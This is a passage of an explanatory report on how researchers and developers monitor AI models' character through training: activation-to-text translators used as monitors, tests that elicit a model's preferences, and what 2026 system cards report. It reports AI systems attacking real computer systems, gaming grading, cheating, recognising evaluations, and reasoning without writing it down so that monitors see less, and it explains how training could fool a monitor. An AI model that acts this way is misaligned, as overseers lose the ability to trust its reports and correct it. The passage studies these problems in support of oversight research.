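Such a record may need to start before reinforcement learning. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining (learning to predict text) combined with supervised fine-tuning (imitating examples of good responses), rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team tested this by giving a pretrained model only the supervised stage. The result surprised them, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. If it does hold, a graph of traits that begins with reinforcement learning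 would be nearly flat, and a supervisor could wrongly conclude that training had no effect on the model's character.

### Turning activity into text

Chess probes, Crafter orderings and persona vectors all require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A tool that translates a network's activity into ordinary sentences doesn't, because its output isn't limited to a preset list. Typically, a second model receives the first model's activations at a given moment and writes a description of them.

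Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools that translate a model's activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic uses these tools as the basis for monitors on models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

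One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, even when nobody penalises it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, there is less to read, so monitors that look directly at its internal activity matter more. The other reason is that Claude and other systems have done things their developers didn't want, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to know what the model was responding to when it acted.

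Such tools are hard to check because a wrong description of a network's activity can be as fluent as a right one. Researchers can test a translator on cases where they know the answer, such as a model they have trained to hold a particular piece of information. They can also edit the activity, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, and see whether the description and the model's behaviour change together.

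The lesson of Google's accident probably applies to these monitors too. If a developer rewarded a model for activity that the translator describes as harmless, training could change the activity, the description or both. The monitor provides the best evidence when training doesn't depend on its output.

### Asking a model to choose

A language model can also be offered choices, as the maze agents were, and the options can be anything that fits in a sentence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, over many pairs, and tested whether the answers fitted a single consistent scale of value, called a utility function. The fitted model resembles the Elo scores from the mazes, except that the utility of each outcome is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

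P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

The study also checked whether the models treat uncertain outcomes consistently. If a model gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, it should value a coin toss between them at 0.5 and prefer it to a guaranteed outcome worth 0.3. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models made more coherent choices. It concludes that capable models develop value systems that their developers did not explicitly program, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

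One objection is that the answers may depend on how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked leading language models survey-style questions about cultural values and found that the answers were highly unstable when the format changed.

A model's choices can fit a preference ranking well even if the model has no stable preferences. For example, if a model always picks the first option and researchers ask every question in both orders, each option wins half the time. These results perfectly fit a ranking in which all outcomes have the same utility, but the model has no preferences about the outcomes and is responding only to the order. Another model might consistently favour A under one wording of the question and B under another. Its choices may fit a ranking very well under each wording, but the two rankings disagree. A coherent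 set of answers therefore shows that the model responds consistently to one kind of question. Researchers can only tell whether the ranking reflects the model's own preferences by repeating the test with other wordings.

Sensitivity to wording matters especially when following a model through training. Suppose a model prefers A in 62% of answers under one wording and 41% under another. If the first figure rises to 68% at the next checkpoint, the rise is much smaller than the gap between the wordings and may mean little. A supervisor would have to use the same varied set of wordings at every checkpoint and look for changes that appear in most of them. *Utility Engineering* compared models of different capability, so it does not show how the scores would change within a single run.

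A maze agent also had to go to the object it chose, whereas a language model only has to name an outcome. It might say it prefers an honest report to a flattering one and still write the flattering one when a user seems to want it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* raises this kind of doubt about inferring behaviour from answers. A test closer to the maze would give the model a task it can finish in two ways and record which it takes. MacDiarmid and colleagues' sabotage test worked this way.

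### What developers report inspecting

Developers publish a system card or safety report with each major model, and the 2026 editions describe several of these signals.

Google monitors both the model's reasoning and its actions, and a dedicated team responds to what the monitors find. According to thezvi, the company calls monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques. Google also scans the training tasks for weaknesses. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), separately assesses the model's alignment, including how often it games its instructions, cheats or goes beyond what it was asked to do. Dragan and Popa say that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

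These results generalise only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Thezvi notes that Argon is much more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it is being evaluated, and reports mixed evidence on whether this changed its results. The same doubt applies to choice tests, but less to records of ordinary training episodes, which the supervisor hasn't staged.

Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI's system cards have included a test of whether a model can control its reasoning on request, for instance by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while it thinks. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 managed this 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. In the accompanying study of more than 13 models, success ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, while the same models controlled their final answers 37.8%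 to 69.3% of the time. OpenAI regards low scores as good news because a model that can't deliberately shape its reasoning can't easily disguise it.

The study also tracked this ability through training and found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced it more than tenfold. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out an accident like Google's. The study measured whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning, while a misplaced penalty changes the reasoning over many updates without any instruction. A model that scores 0.1% could still learn to mention fewer shortcuts if each mention lowers its reward.

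Google DeepMind's July 2026 summary of its safety team's recent work says there is now a tentative industry consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company delayed its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it now assesses how significant changes to its algorithms would affect monitoring before using them in training.
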